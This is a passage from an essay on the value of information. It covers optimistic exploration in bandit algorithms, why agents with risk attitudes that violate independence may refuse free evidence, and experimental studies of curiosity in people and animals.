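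UCB1 gives no bonus for variable rewards as such. An option that had returned 0 half the time and 1 half the time over a thousand rounds would get almost none. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, makes this explicit by distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself. After many tosses of a biased coin, you know its chance of heads accurately, but the next toss is just as random as the first.

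O'Donoghue's agent is risk-seeking only about what it doesn't yet know. It applies the utility function u(x) = τ(exp(x/τ) − 1) to its uncertainty about each option's average payoff. This function is convex, so the agent values an option with an unknown average above its expected payoff, and more so when τ is smaller. Suppose each of Stefánsson and Bradley's two coins pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. The agent values the fair coin at 5, its known average. The other coin has two heads or two tails with equal probability, so its average is either 10 or 0. With τ = 10, the agent values it at 10 × log(½e + ½), or about 6.2, and prefers to toss it, whereas ambiguity-averse people prefer the fair coin. The bonus disappears after one toss because the agent then knows which kind of coin it has.

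One can prove that this attitude pays. The measure is regret, which is the difference between what the agent earns and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. Suppose there are m options and the agent gives option a the score

Kₐ = (its estimate of a's average payoff) + σ²/(2τ(nₐ + 1))

where nₐ is the number of times it has tried the option and σ measures how uncertain it was to begin with. It then chooses at random, with the probability πₐ of choosing a proportional to exp(Kₐ/τ), so that higher scores are more likely to win. The proof for bandit problems has three steps.

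1. The payoff the agent would expect if it knew the best option is at most τ log(exp(K₁/τ) + … + exp(Kₘ/τ)). This holds because a risk-seeking agent never values an uncertain amount below its average, and because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum.
2. That quantity equals the average score of the options the agent chooses plus τ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness that can't exceed log m. The agent's expected payoff is the same average without the bonuses. So its expected regret in one round is at most τ log m plus the average bonus of the option it chooses.
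3. Over T rounds, the first part adds up to at most τT log m. The bonus for an option shrinks each time the agent tries it, in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and over T rounds this series adds up to at most 1 + log T. The bonuses for all m options therefore add up to at most mσ²(1 + log T)/(2τ).

A large τ makes the agent choose too randomly, and a small one makes the bonuses too large. The τ that best balances these effects limits total regret to σ√(2Tm log m (1 + log T)), but the agent must know the number of rounds in advance to choose it. O'Donoghue avoids this by letting τ fall over time, which raises the limit slightly, to 2σ√(Tm log m (1 + log T)).

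With two options and σ = 1, that limit is about 56 after a hundred rounds, 750 after ten thousand and 9,100 after a million, or 0.56, 0.075 and 0.009 per round. In the long run, the agent therefore does almost as well as if it had known the better option from the start. No method can do much better on every problem, because any method's regret must grow at least in proportion to √(Tm) on some problems.

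The guarantee holds on average over the problems that the agent's initial beliefs describe, so an agent whose initial beliefs are badly wrong may do worse. The proof also doesn't imply that an agent should value risk for its own sake. Regret depends only on the payoffs, and a risk-neutral agent has reason to follow the rule because it earns higher payoffs. The agent uses the exponential utility function only to choose what to try, and its designer can adjust τ without changing what the agent is supposed to achieve.

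Optimism is harder to use when the agent has too many situations to list, as in most video games, and has to estimate payoffs with a neural network. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, treats the problem as a game between two players, one choosing the agent's behaviour to maximize the optimistic payoff and the other adjusting τ to keep the optimism as low as possible. The resulting agent did much better than other methods on DeepSea, a test that programs fail if they explore by adding random noise to their actions, and it also improved results on Atari games. But the method needs a good estimate of how uncertain the agent is, and O'Donoghue calls getting accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks a "holy grail" of the field.

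People seem to use a similar rule, with an exception. In *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy had 194 people explore four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On each turn, a participant chose between two of the tables and turned over a card from one of the decks there. At the end, participants said which deck on each table had more cards of a particular colour. They earned 25 cents for each correct answer and nothing for the cards they turned over, so their only reason to prefer a table was what they could learn from it.

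In general, participants chose the table they were more uncertain about. This rule described their choices better than a more sophisticated one, which calculates how much someone is likely to learn from the next card, or a simpler one, which picks the table with the fewest cards turned over. But when participants knew very little about either table, they tended to choose the one they knew better. They also made these choices faster.

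Participants with a stronger general tendency to choose the uncertain table did better on the final test. Those who strongly avoided it when they knew little about either table did no worse than the others. Abir and colleagues conclude that people avoid uncertainty in such cases to save mental effort. The participants weren't assigned their strategies, so the avoiders might still have learned more by exploring differently. Even so, someone with a limited memory may do better to finish learning about one table before starting on another.

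## Why some risk-averse agents should refuse free information

Good's theorem doesn't cover the woman with r(p) = p², and there is free information that she would pay not to hear.

Suppose she has to choose between the Allais lotteries L1 and L2. L1 pays $1,000 for certain. L2 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2–11 and $1,000 on the rest. She values L2 at 990.1, so if she chooses now she takes L1. Before she chooses, someone who has seen the drawn ticket offers to tell her whether it is among the first eleven.

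If it is, she will come to prefer L2, as she did when she was trading lotteries, and if it isn't, her choice makes no difference. Either way she gets what L2 would have paid. Listening is worth 990.1 to her and choosing in ignorance is worth 1,000, so she should refuse to listen. She would pay up to $9.90 to keep the other person quiet.

An ordinary concave utility function never has this effect. An expected utility maximizer prefers L1 to L2 when 0.11u(1,000) is greater than 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2,000). If she learns that the ticket is among the first eleven, she divides both sides by 0.11 to get her new expected utilities. This doesn't change which side is larger, so the announcement can't make her switch from L1 to L2, however cautious she is about money.

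### Wakker's theorem

The problem affects anyone who violates the sure-thing principle, not only those who follow Buchak's formula. Leonard Savage introduced the principle with a story about a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) states the principle generally. In that form it is close to the dominance principle that Ahmed used against Buchak, and it plays the role of the independence axiom when no probabilities are given.

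Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that anyone who violates independence will refuse free information in some situation. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers the gamble "A if a certain event happens, and otherwise C" to the gamble "B if it happens, and otherwise C". Before she chooses, we offer to tell her whether the event has happened. She can foresee that if she listens, she will take B if it has and get C if it hasn't, which amounts to the second gamble. If she doesn't listen, she can choose the first gamble, which she prefers, so she refuses the information.

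In the example above, the event is that the ticket is among the first eleven, A and C are both $1,000, and B is a 10/11 chance of $2,000. But the argument doesn't depend on how the agent values lotteries, so it applies to other theories designed to permit the Allais choices, such as the one Bottomley and Williamson favour. Agents who satisfy independence never lose by listening, and Wakker concludes that an agent who never declines free information must satisfy independence. Ye notes a small gap. If the agent prefers B to A but is indifferent between the two mixtures with C, then without a further assumption the argument shows only that she doesn't mind whether she listens.

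People who avoid unknown odds have the same problem. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose you can choose between two bets that pay £1 million. Bet C wins if you draw red or yellow, and bet D wins if you draw black or yellow. Most people prefer D because they know it has a two-thirds chance of winning. One rule that gives this result is to choose the bet with the highest expected payoff on the worst assumption about the urn. That payoff is about £667,000 for D and £333,000 for C. If you learn that the ball isn't yellow, this rule will make you switch to C, since the chance of red is then at least a third and the chance of black might be zero. If you learn that it is yellow, both bets win. Asking whether the ball is yellow therefore amounts to choosing C, which the rule ranks below D, so you should decline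 to ask.

Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences are transitive. The information must be free, and it must not change what she wants or her beliefs about anything unrelated to it. She must also be unable to commit to a choice beforehand, and must expect to act on whatever preferences she has after learning it. Wakker doesn't assume that she now approves of the choice she will make later. As he points out, that would roughly amount to assuming independence, and the argument would then prove nothing.

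### Evidence that misleads

Pettigrew gives an example in which true information leaves you worse off. In it, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you plan to stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10, so you go out. If it is windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got without the information.

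An expected utility maximizer should still ask whether it is raining. She will get 14, 6 or 8, which averages 9.33, because the answer's expected benefit on a sunny day outweighs its expected harm on a windy one. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that in some situations it isn't rational for a cautious agent to gather more evidence before she decides, because the possible benefits don't make up for the risk that it will mislead her.

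The announcement about the ticket can mislead in the same way. If ticket 1 is the winner, the announcement that the winning ticket is among the first eleven is true, but it leads the woman to give up $1,000 for nothing. If any of the other ten is the winner, hearing the announcement gains her an extra $1,000. She has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of gaining it, so the announcement is worth $90 on average. But with r(p) = p², she weights the loss by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 and the gain by 0.10² = 0.01. The possible loss therefore counts for 19.9 and the possible gain for 10, so listening is worth 9.9 less to her than not listening.

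### When the only goal is accurate belief

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk aversion is rational, even an agent whose only goal is accurate belief can do better by avoiding evidence. Buchak's defenders therefore can't, on this argument, accept that ignorance sometimes has practical benefits while insisting that anyone who wants the truth should look at the evidence.

We can't show this by relabelling the dollars in the Allais lotteries as units of accuracy. We can choose what a lottery pays, but someone's accuracy after seeing evidence depends on what she will then believe, which depends on what she believes now. We therefore need a way to measure accuracy.

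The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If x is your degree of belief in a claim, and v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, your score is −(v − x)². The best possible score is 0. Suppose a woman is 65% confident that a painting is genuine. If she maximizes expected accuracy, she will think 65% is the best degree of belief to have, because any other has a lower expected score. Campbell-Moore and Salow think a rational person should regard her own beliefs this way, because otherwise she would have a reason to change her mind without new evidence.

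The Brier score doesn't have this property for someone with r(p) = p². She values 65% confidence at −0.4225 + 0.65² × 0.30, or about −0.296. A confidence of 50% scores −0.25 whether the painting is genuine or not, so she would rather be undecided, even though her evidence favours its being genuine. To avoid this, Campbell-Moore and Salow require a measure that suits the agent's attitude to risk. For r(p) = p², dividing the Brier score by the larger of x and 1 − x works, where x is her confidence. She then values 65% at −0.455 and 50% at −0.5, so she wants to keep her 65% confidence.

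Now suppose she can take a free test. A favourable result would raise her confidence to 70%, an unfavourable one would lower it to 60%, and the two are equally likely. Campbell-Moore and Salow use these probabilities, and the scores follow from their measure.

| Painting and test result | Probability | Score with the test | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, favourable | 15% | −0.700 | −0.650 |
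| Fake, unfavourable | 20% | −0.600 | −0.650 |
| Genuine, unfavourable | 30% | −0.267 | −0.188 |
| Genuine, favourable | 35% | −0.129 | −0.188 |

The test moves her confidence towards the truth 55% of the time and away from it 45% of the time. By Buchak's formula, the test's value to her is

−0.700 + 0.85² × 0.100 + 0.65² × 0.333 + 0.35² × 0.138 = −0.470

This is lower than the −0.455 she gets without the test, so she should decline the test. A risk-neutral person who uses the Brier score should accept it, since it raises her expected score from −0.2275 to −0.2250.

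Campbell-Moore and Salow extend this result to every measure that treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, never gives a worse score for being closer to the truth, and makes the agent's own degree of belief the best from her own point of view. They prove that for any such measure, and any smooth function r that gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability, there is a case in which the agent should avoid evidence. The theorem applies even if she doesn't update in exactly the standard way, as long as her response to evidence meets a few ordinary conditions.

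Such cases arise when the evidence would change her confidence only a little. If the test would move her to 90% or 40%, she would value it at −0.390 and accept it. A test that settled the question would give her a score of 0. When she is choosing between lotteries, by contrast, very weak evidence does no harm because it doesn't change her choice.

Applying the same function r to accuracy is debatable. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue for it because Buchak treats an attitude to risk as part of how someone pursues her goals, whatever they are. If someone's only goal is accuracy, the practical and intellectual advice she gets should agree. But no single measure of accuracy has the property they want for both a risk-neutral agent and one with r(p) = p², so what counts as accurate must vary with the agent's attitude to risk. They acknowledge that this is awkward for Buchak's theory, which is appealing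 partly because it keeps attitudes to risk separate from values.

They also simplify the problem by considering only one belief at a time. Measures of this kind are hard to find for a person's whole set of beliefs. If she need only think her own degree of belief at least as good as any other, their theorem shows only that avoiding the evidence is at least as good as gathering it. If any reasonable attitude to risk can justify an inquiry, she is always allowed to gather the evidence, because a risk-neutral person would, but she isn't required to. They leave open whether we should reject this kind of risk aversion or accept that avoiding relevant evidence can be rational.

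### Refute, accept or make a plan

Wakker thinks a theory of rational choice should never tell an agent to decline free information, and he offers his result as an argument for independence. But he concedes that the argument may look circular, because whenever someone seems to have a good reason to refuse information, such as fear of bad news, he replies that the information wasn't really free or that it changed something else she cared about.

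Wakker's critics tested this claim in replies published the following year. David Kelsey imagined declining a test for a gene that causes death at around forty because he wouldn't want to live with the knowledge, and asked whether this was irrational. Wakker answered that if the knowledge affected neither what Kelsey did nor how well his life went, he should be indifferent to the test. That is a good answer to this example, since years of dread would make his life worse. But it doesn't show that the woman choosing between lotteries is making a mistake, because she dreads nothing and objects only to what she would do with the information.

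Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, pointed out that Wakker's argument needs a single chance event that affects both options. If separate dice settled the options, an agent who heard both results might be able to pick whichever had turned out better, so she might welcome the information. Separate dice would make no difference to the woman choosing between L1 and L2, because L1 pays the same whatever happens. Sobel still thought Wakker's cases were enough to challenge anyone who considers such preferences rational.

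One can instead accept the refusal, as Buchak does. People often have good reasons to refuse information. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, prefers not to know students' names when grading their papers, because he might give too much weight to a student's previous A. He argues that Good's theorem assumes you are certain to respond rationally to what you learn, and that without this certainty even an expected utility maximizer may be better off not looking. This makes refusing information less strange, but it doesn't support Buchak's theory in particular, because the woman in the example is certain that she will reason perfectly and would still pay $9.90 not to be told.

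A third response is to question how she will choose after listening. So far she has been a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will later prefer and decides accordingly. If she is resolute instead, she can plan to take L1 whatever she hears. This plan is worth 1,000 to her, the same as if she hadn't listened, so the announcement does no harm.

Ye turns this into a general defence of evidence. As with the umbrella and the forecast, a more informative observation gives you more plans to choose from and removes none. So if you are certain to follow the plan that looks best before you observe anything, more evidence can't make you worse off by your present standards. The argument applies to Buchak's theory and most of its rivals. It requires only that adding options never makes an unacceptable option acceptable. Regret theory, for example, doesn't meet this condition.

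Ye doesn't claim that rational people must be resolute. According to Ye, most philosophers who write about the value of evidence seem to prefer sophisticated choice, mainly because a resolute person sometimes has to act against her present preference. The disagreement may depend on whether we see a person as a series of selves with separate interests or as one agent whose life extends over time. But someone who doubts her own resolve could bind herself, for example by signing for L1 before she hears the announcement. Wakker assumes that she can't bind herself, so his argument doesn't apply to her.

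Campbell-Moore and Salow agree that resolute choice makes free evidence acceptable, but call this somewhat trivial. With L1 and L2, it works only because the agent ignores what she hears. Ye suggests that a similar argument can show that evidence is good for accuracy, if the agent is certain to form the beliefs she now plans to form. This is harder to accept, because on the measure used for the painting, the best plan for the woman with r(p) = p² is to remain 65% confident whatever the test shows. She may have reason to stick to a choice of lottery after learning something new, but it is odd to see a relevant test result and resolve not to let it affect her beliefs.

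A resolute person also has to plan for everything in advance. Irving LaValle, who like Sobel replied to Wakker, warned that people who violate independence can't simplify a decision by replacing its later stages with a single value, because this may change which first step they prefer. To be confident of their first step, they would have to consider everything in the future that might matter to them. This is a considerable drawback for someone if planning takes them a lot of time or effort.

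### What she would still want to know

The woman with r(p) = p² does value some information. She would pay up to $10 to learn which ticket had come up. She would then take L1 on ticket 1 and L2 on tickets 2–11, and get $1,000 on the rest. This guarantees her at least $1,000 and gives her a 10% chance of $2,000, a prospect she values at 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 1,010. Learning only whether the ticket was number 1 would be just as useful, because she could then take L2 whenever it was safe. She objects to an answer that would make her switch to L2 without ruling out the ticket on which L2 pays nothing.

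A forager with this attitude to risk should also refuse free information in some cases. When eating an edible fruit was worth 10 and eating a poisonous one −20, watching the monkeys was worth 3.8 to an expected utility maximizer. If the forager has r(p) = p² and sees them eat, he will eat too, because the fruit is then 87% likely to be safe and he will value eating it at about 2.8. But before he watches, he has an 8% chance of being poisoned, a 38% chance of leaving the fruit alone and a 54% chance of a good meal. He values that prospect at −20 + 0.92² × 20 + 0.54² × 10, or about −0.16, so he should walk away without looking at the monkeys. If they ate only 10% of poisonous fruits instead of 20%, watching them would be worth about 1.35 to him, and he should stay and watch.

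## Curiosity as a goal, and whether it is a taste for risk

The forager who stays to watch the monkeys is hoping for a meal. Suppose instead that he is already full and his tribe will leave the forest for good in the morning. Nothing he learns about the yellow-red fruit will be useful to him, but he may still want to know whether it is edible.

Kidd and Hayden (2015) explain in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* that many researchers reserve the word "curiosity" for a desire of this kind, which comes from within. Someone who pays to learn how a gamble will turn out before she bets on it also wants information, but she wants it to make money. The forager could also have a motive unrelated to information. He might enjoy gambles, and want to bite into the fruit because it could be delicious or could make him ill.

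These motives are often hard to tell apart by watching what someone does. Kidd and Hayden imagine a child who picks a risky door over a safe one, and ask whether she is curious or just risk-seeking. Even a desire for reward can look like curiosity. In a simulation in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, one option never gives a reward and the other does half the time. An agent that wants only the reward chooses the second option. So does a very curious agent with no interest in the reward, because only the second option's result is uncertain.

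Kidd and Hayden prefer to call any drive for information "curiosity", whatever the motive. This definition suits scientists who want to study behaviour without settling what motivates animals. But anyone asking whether curiosity is a taste for risk has to distinguish between motives.

### A spread in beliefs

Suppose Nora is 50% confident that a painting is genuine, and she wants only an accurate belief. We can use the Brier score again, but add 1 to it, so that a belief scores 1 minus its squared error and a perfect belief scores 1. At 50% confidence, she scores 0.75 whether or not the painting is genuine.

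A laboratory offers her a free test that is equally likely to leave her 90% or 10% confident. If she ends up at 90%, her expected score will be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91, and by symmetry it will be the same at 10%. The test therefore raises her expected score from 0.75 to 0.91.

In general, someone with confidence x expects a score of 1 − x(1 − x). This function is convex for the same reason that V was convex in the planning argument. Choosing a degree of belief is like choosing an action, and the best choice depends on the evidence. For this score, the expected gain from a test is the variance of the person's confidence after the test. Nora's confidence will move up or down by 0.4, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, which is the difference between 0.91 and 0.75. A test that moved her confidence only to 60% or 40% would raise her expected score by 0.01.

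So Nora likes a spread in what she will believe, but only if it comes from evidence. If a pill made her 90% or 10% confident at random, she would be right only half the time and would score 0.59 on average. Her preference also depends on caring about her average score. The woman with r(p) = p², who is cautious about accuracy itself, sometimes does better by her own standards without a test.

Being curious is different from liking a spread in payoffs. Suppose Nora values every dollar equally and values a full point of accuracy as much as $100. Otto has no interest in the painting, and his utility for x dollars is x²/100, so he likes payoffs to be spread out. They value three offers as follows.

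| Offer | Nora's value, in dollars | Otto's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $50 and the test | 50 + 91 = 141 | 25 |
| $50 and no test | 50 + 75 = 125 | 25 |
| A coin flip between $0 and $100, and no test | 50 + 75 = 125 | 50 |

Nora wants only the test, and Otto wants only the flip. Nora would still gamble if the laboratory tested the painting only for people who accepted an even chance of winning $100 or losing $110, because the gamble costs her $5 on average and the test is worth $16 to her. She would be just as happy to pay a $5 fee instead, and happier to pay $4.

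Curiosity can change the forager's choice in the same way. When he was 60% confident that the fruit was edible, eating it was worth −2 to him on average. But eating it also tells him for certain whether it is edible, which raises his expected accuracy score from 0.76 to 1, so he will eat if he values a point of accuracy at more than about 8.3. Suppose he values it at 10. If he has no other way to find out, he eats. If he can watch the monkeys first and they refuse the fruit, he will be only 16% confident that it is edible. Eating it would then be worth −15.3 on average, and the gain in accuracy would be worth only 1.3, so he doesn't eat. He would eat only if he valued a point of accuracy at more than about 115.

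### News that nobody can use

Nora's score rewards accuracy no matter how late it comes. In Kreps and Porteus's model, which Ergin and Sarver reinterpreted as hidden planning, early news has a value of its own. Suppose the woman whose utility is √x, and who values a coin flip between $0 and $100 at $25, will receive the money next year. She can learn the result today or next year, but can do nothing with the news in the meantime. If she cares only about the expected utility of the money, the flip is worth $25 to her either way.

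In the model, she applies a second function, φ, to the expected utility of her prospects after today's news. Let φ(v) = v². If she hears the result today, her prospects will have a utility of 0 or 10, and the average of 0² and 10² is 50. A sure $50 has a utility of √50, whose square is also 50, so the flip is worth $50 to her. If she has to wait, her prospects today have an expected utility of 5. Its square is 25, the same as for a sure $25, so the flip is worth $25. Hearing early therefore adds $25 to the flip's value. With a concave φ such as √v, she would rather wait, and the flip would be worth only $6.25 if she heard the result today.

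In this model, someone who wants early news is also less cautious about gambles that resolve early. With φ(v) = v², the woman doesn't mind risk if she learns the result at once, but she gives up half the average payoff to avoid the same risk if she has to wait. Ergin and Sarver's point still applies, because private plans might explain her choices. To show that people or animals want news for its own sake, an experiment has to leave them nothing to plan.

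In an experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka let monkeys choose between two gambles. Each gave an even chance of a large or a small squirt of juice after 2.25 seconds. The only difference was that one gamble came with an immediate signal of which squirt was coming, and the monkeys reliably chose that one. Because the gambles had the same prizes and odds, a liking for variable payoffs can't explain the preference.

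Hayden and colleagues then varied the amounts of juice to see how much a monkey would give up for the signal. Monkeys valued it about 25% as much as the juice, and more when the stakes were higher. Kidd and Hayden also report that pigeons will choose an option that averages two food pellets over one that averages three if the poorer option includes a reliable signal of whether food is coming. These pigeons give up a third of their food for information they can't use. Kidd and Hayden warn, though, that an animal might favour information in general because information is usually useful, and researchers can't ask it why it chose.

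People behave similarly. In one experiment, researchers showed 257 people pairs of lotteries, each paying one of five amounts. The participants knew they would receive both prizes whatever they did, but they could see only one straight away. Someone who wants to know her total as accurately as possible should look at the lottery with the wider range. In one version, the wide lottery had a variance of 1,800 and the narrow one 200, so seeing the wide lottery's prize left a variance of 200 in the total, compared with 1,800 after seeing the narrow one's.

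About 17% of participants followed this rule regardless of each lottery's average payout. Another 49% favoured wide lotteries but also higher averages, and 18% responded only to the average. The model of Kreps and Porteus can't explain an interest in higher averages, because the average doesn't affect how much uncertainty about the total remains. The researchers suggest that people look forward to each prize separately and enjoy it more once they are certain of it. *Curiosity or savouring?* describes four more experiments with lottery results that participants couldn't influence. It also finds that people respond both to how uncertain a result is and to whether it is a gain or a loss, so some of what looks like curiosity is a wish for good news.

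Curious people also don't seem to enjoy the uncertainty. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports that people who faced more uncertain lotteries were more curious about the results but less happy, for both gains and losses. They were less happy even when they knew they would see the result. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that curiosity is a drive to escape an unpleasant state. If they are right, curiosity differs from a taste for risk, because curious people want to get rid of the uncertainty that a risk-loving gambler seeks.

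### One choice left or six

The value of useful information depends on how many choices remain, but a liking for variance should not depend on that. Psychologists have used this difference to test whether people are seeking information or variance. In one experiment, 39 people played a series of short games with two slot machines on a screen, and the researchers analysed the results of 34 of them. Each play won points in some games and lost points in others. Participants knew that the machines differed in their average payoff but not in how much the payoff varied around it. The researchers told them which machine to use for the first four plays, and in half the games participants saw one machine's payoff once and the other's three times. They then had either one free choice or six.

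On the first free choice, participants picked the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices, and could use what they learned in the next five, than when they had only one and could not use it. This increase was the same for gains and losses. Participants also picked the less familiar machine more often in games with losses than in games with gains, however many choices remained.

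The researchers call this second tendency uncertainty seeking. But their method only separates the pursuit of usable information from all other motives, so it groups curiosity with a liking for variance. A curious participant has a reason to try the less familiar machine even on the last play, because she will see what it pays.

The data suggest another explanation, which involves neither motive. People may expect machines in general to be less bad than the ones they have seen lose, and less good than the ones they have seen win. Suppose someone has seen the unfamiliar machine lose 60 once and the familiar one lose an average of 60 over three plays, and she gives her prior expectation of −40 the weight of one more play. She will estimate the unfamiliar machine at −50 and the familiar one at −55, so the unfamiliar one looks better. With gains of 60 and a prior expectation of 40, her estimates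 are 50 and 55, so the familiar one looks better. This theory predicts that people will favour the unfamiliar machine most when losses are largest, as the participants did. If people took risks with losses because of the shape of their utility curve, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds, the effect should have been weaker for large losses. But the sample was small, and in the simpler of the two analyses the difference between gains and losses was only just statistically significant.

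People can be curious about the unknown and wary of it in the same task. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, studied 62 people playing a machine with six arms. Players could win or lose one Swiss franc on each of the three blue arms and two on each of the three red arms, and any arm could also pay nothing. On each turn, there was a 1/16 chance for blue and a 1/4 chance for red that all the arms of that colour would change without warning, so that good arms became bad and bad ones good.

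Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts compared several models of how the players chose. One describes a cautious player and lowers an arm's value when the player isn't sure how much it pays. Another directs the player towards arms that have probably just changed. For example, after a surprising result on one red arm, it adds a bonus to the other two. This model described 95% of the players better than the cautious one did, and a model that combined the two was better still for 82%. In 500 simulated sessions of 500 turns, players who followed the combined rule earned the most. Purely cautious players earned more than players who ignored uncertainty and players who sought out the arms they knew least about.

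Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the attraction to changed arms a curiosity motive, but an arm that has just changed may have become profitable, so a player who wanted only money would also have a reason to try it. They also take their simulations to contradict the view that responding to uncertainty is irrational because it violates the sure-thing principle. That seems mistaken, because the principle applies to a player's whole strategy, and a player who cares only about total winnings can assign lower values to unfamiliar arms because doing so earns more over 500 turns.

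People differ in whether they seek or avoid uncertainty. In *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs sometimes jumped. People normally know least about the options that pay badly, because they avoid them, so the experimenters mixed in forced choices to break this link. The 56 people they analysed avoided the more uncertain option slightly on average, but individuals ranged from seeking it out to shunning it. These differences were fairly stable when the same people played again on another day (a correlation of 0.49). People who felt more anxious tended to avoid uncertainty more (a correlation of −0.32 between anxiety and seeking uncertainty).

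The options' uncertainty affected choices much less than their expected reward did. Leaving the difference in uncertainty out of the model made its predictions about 0.1 percentage points worse, compared with 7.3 for expected reward and 5.7 for the habit of repeating the last choice. When Paunov and colleagues ignored such habits, the effect of uncertainty looked larger than it was, which may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

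### Pens that might give a shock

In all these experiments, the worst that could happen was a small loss of money or juice. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan tested whether people would risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. They left students in a waiting room with trick pens, some of which gave a 60-volt electric shock when clicked (Pacific Standard, *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*). They told 27 students which pens were rigged and another 27 only that some were (Scientific American, *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*). The first group's pens had a green dot if they were safe and a red dot if they gave a shock, while the second group's pens all had a yellow dot. On average, students who knew which pens were rigged clicked one green pen and two red ones, and students who didn't know clicked about five pens (ZME Science).

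In a second study, each student had ten pens of every colour, and again they clicked the yellow ones most. In a third, 53 students sat at computers with 48 buttons that played sounds. The buttons were marked "nails", "water" or "?", and the "?" buttons didn't show which sound they would play. People who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it reported feeling worse than people who knew what to expect, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*.

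A liking for pain can't explain these results, since the students could have clicked the red pens more. Boredom explains some of the clicking, because students clicked even pens whose effect they knew, but it doesn't explain why they preferred the yellow ones. A liking for variance might explain that preference. Clicking a yellow pen settles a question, but it is also a gamble between a shock and nothing, so both Nora and Otto would enjoy it. To separate curiosity from a liking for variance, one could offer to tell the students which pens were rigged. Nora would then leave the pens alone, while Otto would rather not be told, so that clicking remained a gamble.

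*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes experiments in which people could give themselves shocks while they sat and thought. When they could choose among four kinds of shock, most tried them all. They showed no clear preference for strong shocks, which would suggest thrill-seeking, or for shocks of random strength. Fewer people shocked themselves in the study where they could try each strength beforehand, as one would expect if they wanted to find out what the shocks felt like, since a thrill depends less on the shock being new. However, this comparison is between two separate studies, and a few people gave themselves hundreds of shocks, which is more than anyone needs to learn how a shock feels.

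### Whether it is rational to want to know

Decision theory doesn't specify what an agent should want, so she may want to know whether a painting is genuine, just as she may want stamps or money. But her curiosity has to be consistent, like any other preference. Nora values a point of accuracy at $100, so she should pay up to $16 for the test that moves her confidence to 90% or 10%, and up to $25 for one that settles the question. If she would pay $16 for the first and only $5 for the second, she is paying for something other than accuracy.

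The same reasoning permits her to take risks for knowledge, even very large ones. The essay *The Dead-Curious Cat and the Joyless Immortal* describes curiosity as a search for joy in the unknown, with or without material benefit, and accepts that this search may kill the curious person. It contrasts this with collecting information out of worry, as a company does when it pays for research to protect itself from competitors. On this view, someone who cares only about living as long as possible gives up the joy of discovery. A person who understands the danger, and would rather see the far side of the mountain than live ten more years, isn't making an error that decision theory can identify. But the essay is wrong to suggest that this joy always requires risking death, since its own examples include looking at the stars and through microscopes.

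The students with the pens are harder to defend in this way. Hsee and Ruan conclude that curious people will act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect bad consequences. In *The Pandora Effect*, a blog post named after the paper, jdt reports that people who gave in felt worse, and that people were less tempted when they first imagined how a bad result would feel. If briefly imagining a bad result is enough to change someone's mind, she probably hadn't decided that the knowledge was worth it. Her interest in the pens isn't irrational, but she may have misjudged how much it was worth to her to satisfy it.

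An agent can also be curious about things that aren't worth knowing. Suppose it gives equal weight to every question, including how the next coin will land. Before each toss it expects a score of 0.75, and after seeing the result it scores 1, a gain of 0.25. The test on the painting gains only 0.16, so the agent should watch coin tosses instead, and it need never stop, because every toss raises a new question. Television static would attract it even more, because each of the thousands of specks raises a question.

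One remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. Its predictions of a fair coin are no better on the thousandth toss than on the first, so it earns no reward for improvement and stops watching. Human infants do something similar. Kidd and Hayden report that seven- and eight-month-olds watching a sequence of events were most likely to look away when the next event was either very predictable or very surprising.

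Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, explain such patterns by asking what an agent should explore if it wants its knowledge to be useful. Let p be the chance that the agent will meet a certain thing again, and c the chance that it already knows how to respond. The total value of its knowledge is

V = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

If the agent has met a thing h times, then c = 1 − e^(−γh), where γ is how quickly it can learn about that thing. One more encounter therefore raises V at the rate

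Ω = γp(1 − c)

Dubey and Griffiths propose that human curiosity roughly follows Ω. The agent should be most curious about things that it will probably meet again, can learn about quickly and doesn't yet understand. It should have no interest in static, because γ is zero for static.

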